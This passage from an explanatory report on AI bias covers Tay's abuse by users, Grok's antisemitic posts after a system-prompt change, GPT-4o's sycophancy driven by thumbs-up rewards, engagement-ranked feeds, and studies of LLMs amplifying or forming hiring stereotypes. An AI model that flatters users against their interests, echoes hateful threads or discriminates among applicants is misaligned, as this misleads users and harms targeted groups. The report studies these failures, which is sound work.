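The abuse was unfair to the groups it targeted. It fits the strict sense of emergent bias well because Microsoft had designed Tay for users who would chat in good faith, even though the attackers' prejudices existed before Tay did. The company accepted responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. It also concluded that developers cannot predict every misuse of a system without releasing it to the public, which means some people will encounter the failures first.

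### Grok in July 2025

Grok answers questions on X when users tag it in a post. On 8 July 2025, it began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". In one exchange, a troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". According to Czopek (2025) in PolitiFact, Grok replied that people with such surnames, which it described as often Jewish, kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. It named Hitler when asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem.

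xAI attributed this to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update accidentally restored a set of old instructions. These made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours. The statement describes a change in the instructions and surrounding code and does not mention any new training.

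To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions and compared the results. It identified three passages as responsible:

- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's "tone, context and language" and reflect them in its answer.
- It should "reply to the post just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

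None of these lines mentions Jews. The second and third instructed Grok to match the conversation, so a hostile thread produced a hostile reply. xAI said these two lines led Grok to reinforce views that users had already expressed, including hate speech. The first line weakened the restraint that might have stopped this. An instruction to sound human would probably do little harm in a thread about gardening, and an instruction not to fear offending people need not produce antisemitism if nobody has raised the subject, but the combination was much more dangerous in a thread full of bigotry.

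The instructions and the thread don't fully explain what Grok wrote. The troll's post about the flood did not contain Grok's theory about Jewish surnames or the antisemitic catchphrase "every damn time" that Grok added. Grok probably learned both from its training text, which included posts from X, according to an expert Czopek interviewed. Most likely, Grok learned the stereotype in training, the thread made it relevant, and the instructions allowed Grok to express it. This would also fit the evidence that post-training can hide an association without removing it.

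xAI's account comes from a company with an interest in blaming a brief technical error. The company had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding weekend, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That change may have contributed, although the worst posts came only after the later update. Nor was this Grok's first such failure. In May it had expressed doubt about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed the South Africa replies on an unauthorised change to the instructions.

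Grok's posts were plainly unfair to Jewish people. The immediate cause was in the instructions, so xAI could remove it quickly, and the company then published the new system prompt. Elon Musk had also asked X users to post "politically incorrect" facts for training Grok, and the replies included false claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that Michelle Obama is a man. If a model learned claims like these in training, deleting a line from its system prompt would not remove them.

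### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively agreeable, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began to reverse it three days later.

In this case, bias entered mainly through user ratings. OpenAI's post-training uses several weighted reward signals to measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

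This can change a model's behaviour. For example, when a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, the model could give a candid answer or a flattering one.

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 10% weight on thumbs | Total with 50% weight on thumbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Training favours the candid answer when the thumbs signal has little weight, but the flattering answer when that weight exceeds 37.5%. This change happens even though nobody has decided that the model should flatter people and neither answer's individual scores have changed.

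In an early assessment, OpenAI similarly believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback probably made the shift worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback alone.

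The tests before release missed the problem because they also relied on user approval. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those to the old one, partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If flattery earns more approval, it will improve a model's results in such a test just as it does in training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the user results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

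Thumbs-up clicks are a form of collective social data. Each click records a reaction to one answer, often before the user knows whether the advice is good. OpenAI said it had focused too much on this short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

GPT-4o's flattery was undesirable and may have been dangerous for people in a mental health crisis, but there is no evidence that it systematically disadvantaged one group. It is therefore not bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense. The same mechanism could produce bias if, for example, users in one country rewarded answers that insulted a minority. OpenAI first reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, but removing it required returning to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

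### Feeds that learn from engagement

Social media feeds have relied on this kind of feedback for much longer. In 2023, Twitter's ranking software predicted ten kinds of engagement for each post, including whether a user would repost it, reply to it or linger on it for two minutes. It then showed people the posts with the best predictions. What people do (which economists call their revealed preferences) can differ considerably from what they say they want (their stated preferences).

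Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking software would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The comparison matters because people choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets even in a chronological feed.

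The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
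| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, users liked the engagement feed very slightly more than the chronological feed. But its political tweets were angrier than those in the chronological feed, and users wanted them less. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds at a single moment.

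Ranking posts by what people say they want would not necessarily remove the bias. Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Those tweets may have included few friendly posts by political opponents, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from might do better.

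#### Why replies matter

A later study suggests why people engage with posts that conflict with their values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They surveyed the participants on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the values expressed in the posts the participants saw. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, but posts that the ranking software promoted tended to conflict with them.

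The conflict came mainly from replies. People often reply to posts they disagree with, and although replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, the software seemed to give them extra weight. Suppose it counts a like as 1 point and a reply as 10. A post that pleases people has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, for an expected score of 0.20. A post that angers them has a 1% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, for an expected score of 0.41. The second post gets less than half as many reactions but ranks higher. If people then argue with it, the software gets more data showing that they engage with such posts, and it shows them more of the same kind.

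The effect was stronger for Democrats, and Epstein told 404 Media that the reason was unclear. Democrats may reply more often to posts they oppose, or X may have more right-wing content for them to oppose. The study was observational, so it does not prove that replies caused the mismatch. However, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that people's angry replies had been causing them to see more of the kind of content they were replying to. He said that X had since given much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this had reduced "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

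Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, wants platforms to treat people's stated values as seriously as engagement, according to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026). His team has built a browser extension that reorders a feed to reflect those values. The researchers acknowledge that this could create an echo chamber, a concern that also applied to Milli and colleagues' reordered feed.

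#### Turning the feed on and off

The strongest evidence that a feed can have lasting effects comes from a randomised experiment. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved some political opinions to the right. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch did not measurably change which party they supported or how they felt about the two parties.

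Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it, probably because it had changed whom they followed. Users who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. The two groups had originally chosen different feeds, so they may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. But if this explanation is right, a platform cannot undo all the effects of a biased feed by switching it off, and a chronological feed is not a fully neutral baseline for studies like Milli and colleagues'.

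#### Are engagement feeds unfair to anyone?

Showing people more anger than they want is undesirable, but it is not unfair to a group if it affects everyone in the same way. Other effects differ by group. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Users' automatic reactions therefore reduced the audience for people from other groups. This is a good candidate for bias in the full sense, since few would defend race or religion as a reason to show someone's posts to fewer people.

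The political case is harder to judge. Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in X's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, compared with 3% for liberal posts. Posts from news organisations were 58% less likely to appear. The feed's ranking rule systematically disadvantages news organisations without mentioning them, as the airline ranking did with foreign carriers. Whether this is unfair depends on whether engagement is a reasonable basis for deciding what people see, and users' own answers suggest it is a poor basis for political posts.

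It is also uncertain whether anyone chose the political tilt. X's owner can change the ranking at any time, and the researchers note that its effects may depend on the owner's preferences. But they cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, six years before Musk bought the platform.

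## Does a model copy society's bias or enlarge it?

Ranking software can show people more anger than they want to see. Language and image models might similarly exaggerate the stereotypes in their training data. Better data should fix the problem if a model only copies its data, but if training or use strengthens the bias, even mildly skewed data could produce a heavily skewed system.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions in its text, which is a reason to expect it to copy society's bias rather than enlarge it. Hu and colleagues' results fit this view because most of the models they studied favoured "us" over "them" about as much as human writing does.

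Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that models enlarge society's bias rather than simply mirror it. They say that studies typically find stronger biases in models' outputs than in the training data or in people, and that many biases have grown with each generation of models. They add that people who work with a biased system adopt its bias, and that these people's decisions then feed into the data for the next model. Their paper is a short commentary on earlier experiments, a few of them by two of its authors, so the strength of its argument depends on what those experiments measured.

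### Compared with what?

Amplification means that a bias is stronger in a system's output than in some baseline. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measure it for pictures of people in a given job:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures, and T is the percentage in the training pictures. If women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones, A is 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points.

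The result depends on what T stands for. Suppose an image generator shows men in 90% of its pictures of some job. These invented figures give three different results for the same system.

| Baseline | Men in the baseline | Amplification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training pictures | 90% | 0 points |
| People's guesses about the job | 75% | 15 points |
| Employment statistics | 60% | 30 points |

This generator's images exaggerate reality by 30 points, even though it copies its training data perfectly. The exaggeration was already in the data because of which pictures people chose to take and post.

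The formula also treats an even split as the absence of bias. A generator that showed equal numbers of men and women in a job where 90% of workers are men would score −40 against employment statistics, although its pictures would be inaccurate.

Several of the studies behind Marin-Llobet and colleagues' claim compare models with people. Another, by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that image generators amplify stereotypes, but Seshadri and colleagues say it measures this against real-world statistics. Neither kind of comparison can show whether a model exaggerated the bias in its training data.

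### How one pass can amplify

Suppose 60% of the texts that mention a job link it with men, and a model learns this proportion exactly. If the software picks answers at random according to the model's probabilities, it will answer "man" 60% of the time. If it always picks the most likely answer, it will answer "man" every time. The model's probabilities match the data in both cases, but always picking the most likely answer enlarges the bias by 40 percentage points.

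Always giving the most likely answer also maximizes accuracy. If the split between two answers is 60/40, this strategy is correct 60% of the time, while answering at random in the same proportions is correct only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training a system for accuracy therefore favors exaggerating the split, especially when the system has little other information about the case.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed that a model can enlarge the bias in its training data, using a task unrelated to social groups. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose "more sad" for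 65% of new sets.

To find out why, they trained the same network on other labels. Bias here means the percentage of "more sad" answers above 50.

| Training labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad" | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers, 63% of them correct | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight tilt to "more sad" | 3 | 50 |

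With nearly correct labels, the network could learn to judge the faces, and it copied the small bias without enlarging it. With random labels that had the same three-point tilt, the faces didn't help predict the labels, so the network did best by answering "more sad" every time, which matched 53% of them. Data from a crowd is often noisy, so this is a plausible way for bias to be amplified, although a language model that picks its words partly at random may not behave like a network that gives one fixed answer.

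### Stable Diffusion and its training captions

The best evidence for the view that models copy society's bias comes from Seshadri and colleagues' measurements of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator whose training pictures and captions are public. For each of 62 jobs, they generated 500 pictures with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the share of women in these pictures with the share in training pictures whose captions named the job.

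At first, the model seemed to amplify bias by more than 12 points. But people write captions differently from prompts. A caption is more likely to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had captions that gave the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The prompts never mentioned gender, so many of the training pictures of women had captions unlike the prompts. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using captions that matched the prompts more closely.

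| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Short prompts, all captions naming the job | 12.57 |
| Short prompts, captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Short prompts, captions with the most similar wording | 6.76 |
| Short prompts, similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions used as prompts, only those without gender words | 2.05 |

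The figure of 0.68 makes the model look as if it copies bias almost exactly, but part of that result is trivial. If a caption asks for a "young female mechanic", the model only has to follow the instruction, and it matched the stated gender 98% of the time. The last row is a fairer test because the model had to choose the gender itself, and amplification was still only about two points.

For prompts that began "A portrait photo of", almost nine points of amplification remained even after the researchers used similar captions without gender words. *Fair Diffusion* (2023), which also compared Stable Diffusion with its training data, found no clear tendency to amplify bias for specific jobs. The gender bias for designers was smaller in the generated pictures than in the training data.

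Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing images generated from short prompts with training images whose captions were worded differently. Few people write prompts that resemble training captions, so someone who types a short prompt will still see a smaller share of female engineers than the training collection contains. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts, which might reduce the gap without changing the training images.

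### Age and gender in pictures and text

Comparing a model's output with real-world statistics instead measures how far the data and the model together depart from the facts. This is hard to do for most stereotypes, because traits such as laziness have no reliable statistics, but it is easier for age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia, IMDb and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men.

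The census gives age and gender together only for whole industries, so the researchers could not check individual jobs against it. In sales, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google's pictures showed the reverse. The pictures also showed a larger age gap for jobs with higher status and pay, though the relationship was weak (correlations of about 0.1).

Some of the skew comes from who is pictured rather than from misjudging faces. In a collection of IMDb pictures with verified ages, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones. Such a collection can mislead even if every picture is accurate, because someone chose whom to photograph and whose pictures to post.

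Text shows the same pattern. The researchers measured how strongly GPT-2 Large associated each of 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" or "chairman of the board", with men and with old age. Categories more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed similar patterns.

The researchers then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger and had almost a year less experience than those with male names. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it gave higher scores to older applicants, and the advantage of age was greater for men. It also scored young women higher than young men, so it was not biased against women at every age.

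Guilbeault and colleagues' study does not show that ChatGPT enlarged the bias in its training text, although they call this amplification. The 1.6-year gap is much smaller than the gap among celebrities on IMDb, and pictures of celebrities are a poor substitute for the text ChatGPT learned from. The study does show that ChatGPT's output differs from census data and could spread the error through hiring.

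*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compares a language model for medical text with its training corpus. The model's associations contradicted the corpus in 65.6% of the significant findings overall and in 80% of those for Black patients. The audit concludes that the model generated most of its bias rather than inheriting it.

This contradiction is evidence that the model doesn't simply copy bias, but it doesn't show that the model enlarges it. ClinicalBERT also builds on a general language model that had already learned from other text, so some of the associations may have come from that earlier training.

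### Do people adopt a system's bias?

People can also adopt a bias that a system has produced. In the next stage of Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, 50 new participants judged each set of faces, then saw the network's answer and could change their own. The main measure was their first answer to each set, given before they saw the network's. They began with no overall bias (49.9% "more sad"). By the last block of trials, 61% of their first answers were "more sad".

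Other participants went through the same procedure with answers from people, and their bias did not grow. Two more groups were misled about the source. One saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person, the other saw human answers but thought they came from an AI, and both reached 55%. Both the network's stronger bias and people's readiness to trust an AI therefore seem to have contributed.

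The influence can also make people's judgments more accurate. In a separate task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A biased algorithm influenced them just as much, but they thought it had influenced them less.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a social stereotype. They asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose the most likely financial manager from six faces of different races and genders, both before and after seeing these pictures. They chose a white man in 32% of trials before and 38% after. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead did not change its choices significantly. The researchers measured the effect immediately afterwards and don't know how long it lasts.

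Guilbeault and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in an experiment with 459 Americans. Some searched Google for pictures of people in various jobs, while others searched for unrelated things such as apples. The second group guessed that workers were about two years younger in jobs they associated with women than in jobs they associated with men. The gap was about 0.8 years wider in the group that had looked at pictures of the jobs.

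#### Hiring with a biased assistant

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview for each job. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified, and anyone who rejected that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

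Participants made their first choice without AI, then saw recommendations that were either neutral or biased. The researchers based the moderate level of bias on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés. These are the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | Recommendations favouring white candidates | People favouring white candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
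| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference on their own, but when they used a moderately biased AI, they copied its bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. When the AI's bias was total, they resisted it only slightly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

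The participants copied the system's bias and did not enlarge it. The design may also overstate how easily recruiters would follow the AI's advice. With four equally good candidates and four minutes to decide, participants could use that advice as a convenient tie-breaker and lost nothing by following it. A recruiter who can see that one candidate is better has a reason to disagree with the AI. But many real applicants are hard to tell apart, and the results suggest that having a person approve each decision is weak protection against bias in those cases.

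### When models learn from their own output

Marin-Llobet and colleagues warn of a loop in which a model's biased output influences people, those people produce biased data, and the next model learns from that data. The experiments above cover only parts of this loop. Glickman and Sharot, for example, did not train a second network on answers from the people influenced by the first.

A simpler loop leaves people out. Suppose again that 60% of the original texts link a job with men. A developer trains a model, has it write new texts, and trains the next model on a mixture of half original and half generated text. This repeats every round. If p is the share of the current training data that links the job with men, then the next share is

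p(next) = 0.3 + 0.5 f(p)

The 0.3 is the contribution of the original texts (half of 60%), and f(p) is the share of the model's own texts that link the job with men. Assume the model exaggerates moderately:

f(p) = p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

This formula squares the odds. Odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 4, so 60% in the data becomes 69% in the output. Developers can produce the same effect with a common setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours more likely words.

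| Round | Training data linking the job with men | Model's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 60% | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 77% |
| 2 | 68% | 82% |
| 3 | 71% | 86% |
| 4 | 73% | 88% |
| 5 | 74% | 89% |
| Eventually | 75% | 90% |

The association settles at 75% because the model then outputs 90%, and averaging that with the 60% in the original texts gives 75% again. Without the original texts, the association would pass 96% in three rounds and approach 100%.

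A loop amplifies bias only if each pass exaggerates it. If each model copied its data exactly, f(p) would equal p and the share would stay at 60%. The amount of amplification also depends on how much original text remains in the mixture.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested a real loop with a small language model and short biographies of people in 28 professions. In one version, the model completed biographies from their opening words, so roughly half of the new training text was still written by humans. The model then trained on the results, and the cycle repeated five times. After each round, the researchers tested how accurately the model identified men's and women's professions from human-written biographies. They summarised the differences in a gender gap score, where zero means equal accuracy.

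The gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds. It moved further in favour of women for nurses and further in favour of men for professors, so the loop strengthened existing associations. The gap began to widen in the first round, when the model's score on a general knowledge test had hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only general ability would have missed it.

The other results are less consistent. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then, the model's general knowledge score was 24.6%, about what guessing would score on a four-option test, so the smaller gap may only mean that the model had stopped working properly. On a separate test of gender stereotypes, the version that completed biographies ended slightly less biased than it began.

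When the researchers started each round from a fresh copy of the model and changed only the training text, the gap still rose, but less steadily. This suggests that the generated text itself carries the stronger bias. The experiment used one dataset and a model with half a billion parameters, so it shows that such a loop can increase bias, but not how fast this would happen in a large commercial model.

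### Does bias grow with each generation?

If loops like these dominated, newer models should be more biased than older ones. Marin-Llobet and colleagues believe many biases do follow this trend. A result from earlier in this report is consistent with their view, since GPT-4o had a stronger tendency than GPT-3.5 to describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of job applications that were identical except for the applicant's name and asked whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points found among large US employers in an earlier field experiment. It also favoured men by 1.9 points.

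None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either measure.

The study rules out steady growth in this kind of bias, but the reversal depends heavily on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023 that it tested. Gao and colleagues point out that a preference for Black applicants or women is still a bias. Names are also an obvious cue, and a test that uses them with yes-or-no answers could easily miss the covert biases that most worry Marin-Llobet and colleagues.

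The direction of a bias can depend on what the model is asked. According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified than men with the same résumé, but recommended lower pay for them. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also found a pay gap. Five models were given male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The two versions had the same work history, education and skills, but the models estimated salaries between 1% and 2.8% higher for the male ones.

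Part of that gap came from wording, because the male versions used descriptions such as "technical" where the female ones used "understanding". With identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. A model could therefore look biased towards women in a test of interview decisions and towards men in a test of pay.

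Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training caused the reversal they found, but they did not test the models before that stage. A new generation of models usually also differs from the last in its data and size. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, points out that each stage of training could amplify, preserve or weaken a bias, and that no study has yet traced an imbalance in the data through every stage.

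## Can a model form a bias that was not in its data?

The amplification experiments all started from a bias already in some data. To find out whether a model can form a new one, researchers can test it on invented groups, since the training text should contain no stereotypes about them.

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can form new biases, using a game that psychologists had used to study how people form stereotypes. The model acts as a consultant to the mayor of a fictional city and fills jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and four candidates, one each from groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model picks one and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. Its goal is to make as many successful hires as possible.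 Every candidate has the same 90% chance of success in every job, but the researchers don't tell the model this.

The game involves no further training. The model learns only from the record of earlier rounds, which remains in the conversation.

### Exploring or repeating what worked

Players of this game must trade off exploration (trying candidates from other groups to learn about them) against exploitation (repeating a choice that has already worked). Suppose the first Aima hired as a doctor fails, which happens 10% of the time by chance. A manager who then hires only Tufas as doctors will succeed nine times out of ten and see no reason to stop. No other Aima gets the job, so nothing corrects the bad impression. An overly good impression is easier to correct, because the manager keeps hiring from that group and sees some of the hires fail.

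Such bad luck is common. With four groups and four kinds of job, there are 16 possible first tries, and the chance that at least one fails is 81%.

Stereotyping also harms only the candidates here, not the manager. The expected number of successes is 36 out of 40 however the manager divides the jobs between the groups.

### The stratification index

Wu and colleagues sorted the jobs into four classes by how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers only on competence, childcare aides only on warmth, and janitors on neither. The stratification index measures how strongly a decision-maker concentrates each group in particular classes. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

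H = −(sum of p × log₂ p over the four classes)

Here p is the share of a group's hires that fall in a class. Entropy is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes, so the index is

stratification index = 2 − (mean of H over the four groups)

The researchers then average this over all games. These are the values for a single group:

| Share of the group's hires in each class | Entropy | 2 − entropy |
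| --- | --- | --- |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2 | 0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 2 |

Random hiring scores 0.25 rather than 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs in a game, and ten random jobs rarely divide evenly among four classes.

The researchers ran 30 games for each model and way of prompting, and compared the results with those of 200 people who had played the same game.

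| Decision-maker | Stratification index |
| --- | --- |
| Random hiring | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the frontier models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The average frontier model thus separated the groups more strictly than it would have by splitting each group evenly between two classes of job, and o3 came close to giving each group a single class. Newer and larger models generally scored higher. Claude 3 Haiku did no worse than random hiring, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 had an index more than eight times as high. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test for existing stereotypes, tended to do worse in the hiring game, so a good result on such a test is little evidence of whether a model will form new ones. The newest models in the study date from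 2025, and the trend may not have continued since.

Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes, but those inferences were not accurate. In another version of the game, each group was best at one class of job, with a 90% chance of success, while the other groups had chances of 85%, 80% and 75%. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Doubling the number of rounds made no difference. The test was hard, because 40 rounds allow only two or three tries for each combination of group and job class, and even a careful explorer would often have been wrong. Still, the results show that the models' stereotypes had almost nothing to do with the groups' actual abilities.

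### Was the bias really new?

If a model had learned an association with the sound of "Weki" in training, it would tend to give Wekis the same jobs in every game. Wu and colleagues therefore measured how much each group's mix of jobs differed between games, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so the groups' roles changed a good deal from game to game.

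For comparison, the researchers repeated the experiment with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates and with jobs that people stereotypically associate with those groups. The models separated the groups about as strongly as before, but the pattern changed much less between games.

| Model | Invented groups | Real groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.51 | 0.28 |
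| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering directly | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning step by step | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With real groups, the models mostly reproduced stereotypes they already had. With invented groups, the roles depended on what happened in each game.

A further check is less convincing. The researchers gave five models 400 separate vacancies, each with no history, and found stratification scores between 0.026 and 0.234. They note that all of these are below the 0.25 for random hiring, but that figure applies to games of 40 hires. Random unevenness shrinks as the number of hires grows, and with 400 it should be only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.234 when it answered directly, may therefore have started with some association between names and jobs. Its patterns also varied the least between games (0.30). The evidence of a newly formed bias is much stronger for Gemini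 2.5 Flash, which scored about 0.04 without a history and 0.60 for variation between games.

This is the clearest case so far of novel bias as defined at the start of this report. It also meets Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, at least within a single game, because one group keeps losing access to good jobs because of luck. Over many games, no group loses consistently. But an employer that uses one hiring agent with a lasting memory is playing only one game. Every applicant from the unlucky group would face the same stereotype there, though another employer's agent might have the opposite one.

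Real employers seldom learn immediately whether a hire has worked out, so such a bias would probably form more slowly than in the game.

### What reduced the stereotyping

Asking the models to reason step by step usually reduced stratification a little. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, reduced it significantly in only one of the four models tested. The effect also did not depend on the hiring story or on earning points. When the task was to resettle refugees or assign military conscripts, with no points at stake, the average scores were 1.13 and 1.26.

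Lowering every candidate's chance of success to 10% led to more exploration, because most choices failed. When answering directly, GPT-4o then spread its hires as evenly as random hiring would. But when the researchers gave each job the success rate that GPT-4o itself had estimated, from 6% to 87%, its score rose to 0.82.

Giving the model more information about the candidates also helped. In the refugee version, adding age and education lowered the score by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. A model seems to rely less on group membership when it has a more plausible explanation for why some people succeed.

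The researchers also tried four kinds of instruction. One told the model to be fair, another appealed to its own values, and a third described the city as one that values fairness. These three sometimes worked. The fourth added a reward for diversity to the model's goal, and it brought every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash below the level of random hiring.

The reward for spreading jobs evenly changes what counts as success, but not the model's tendency to generalise from a few cases. It also lowers the number of successful hires if some groups really are better suited to certain jobs, for example because of differences in education. An employer would need to know whether such differences exist before deciding to use the reward, and the models were bad at finding out.

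### The naming game

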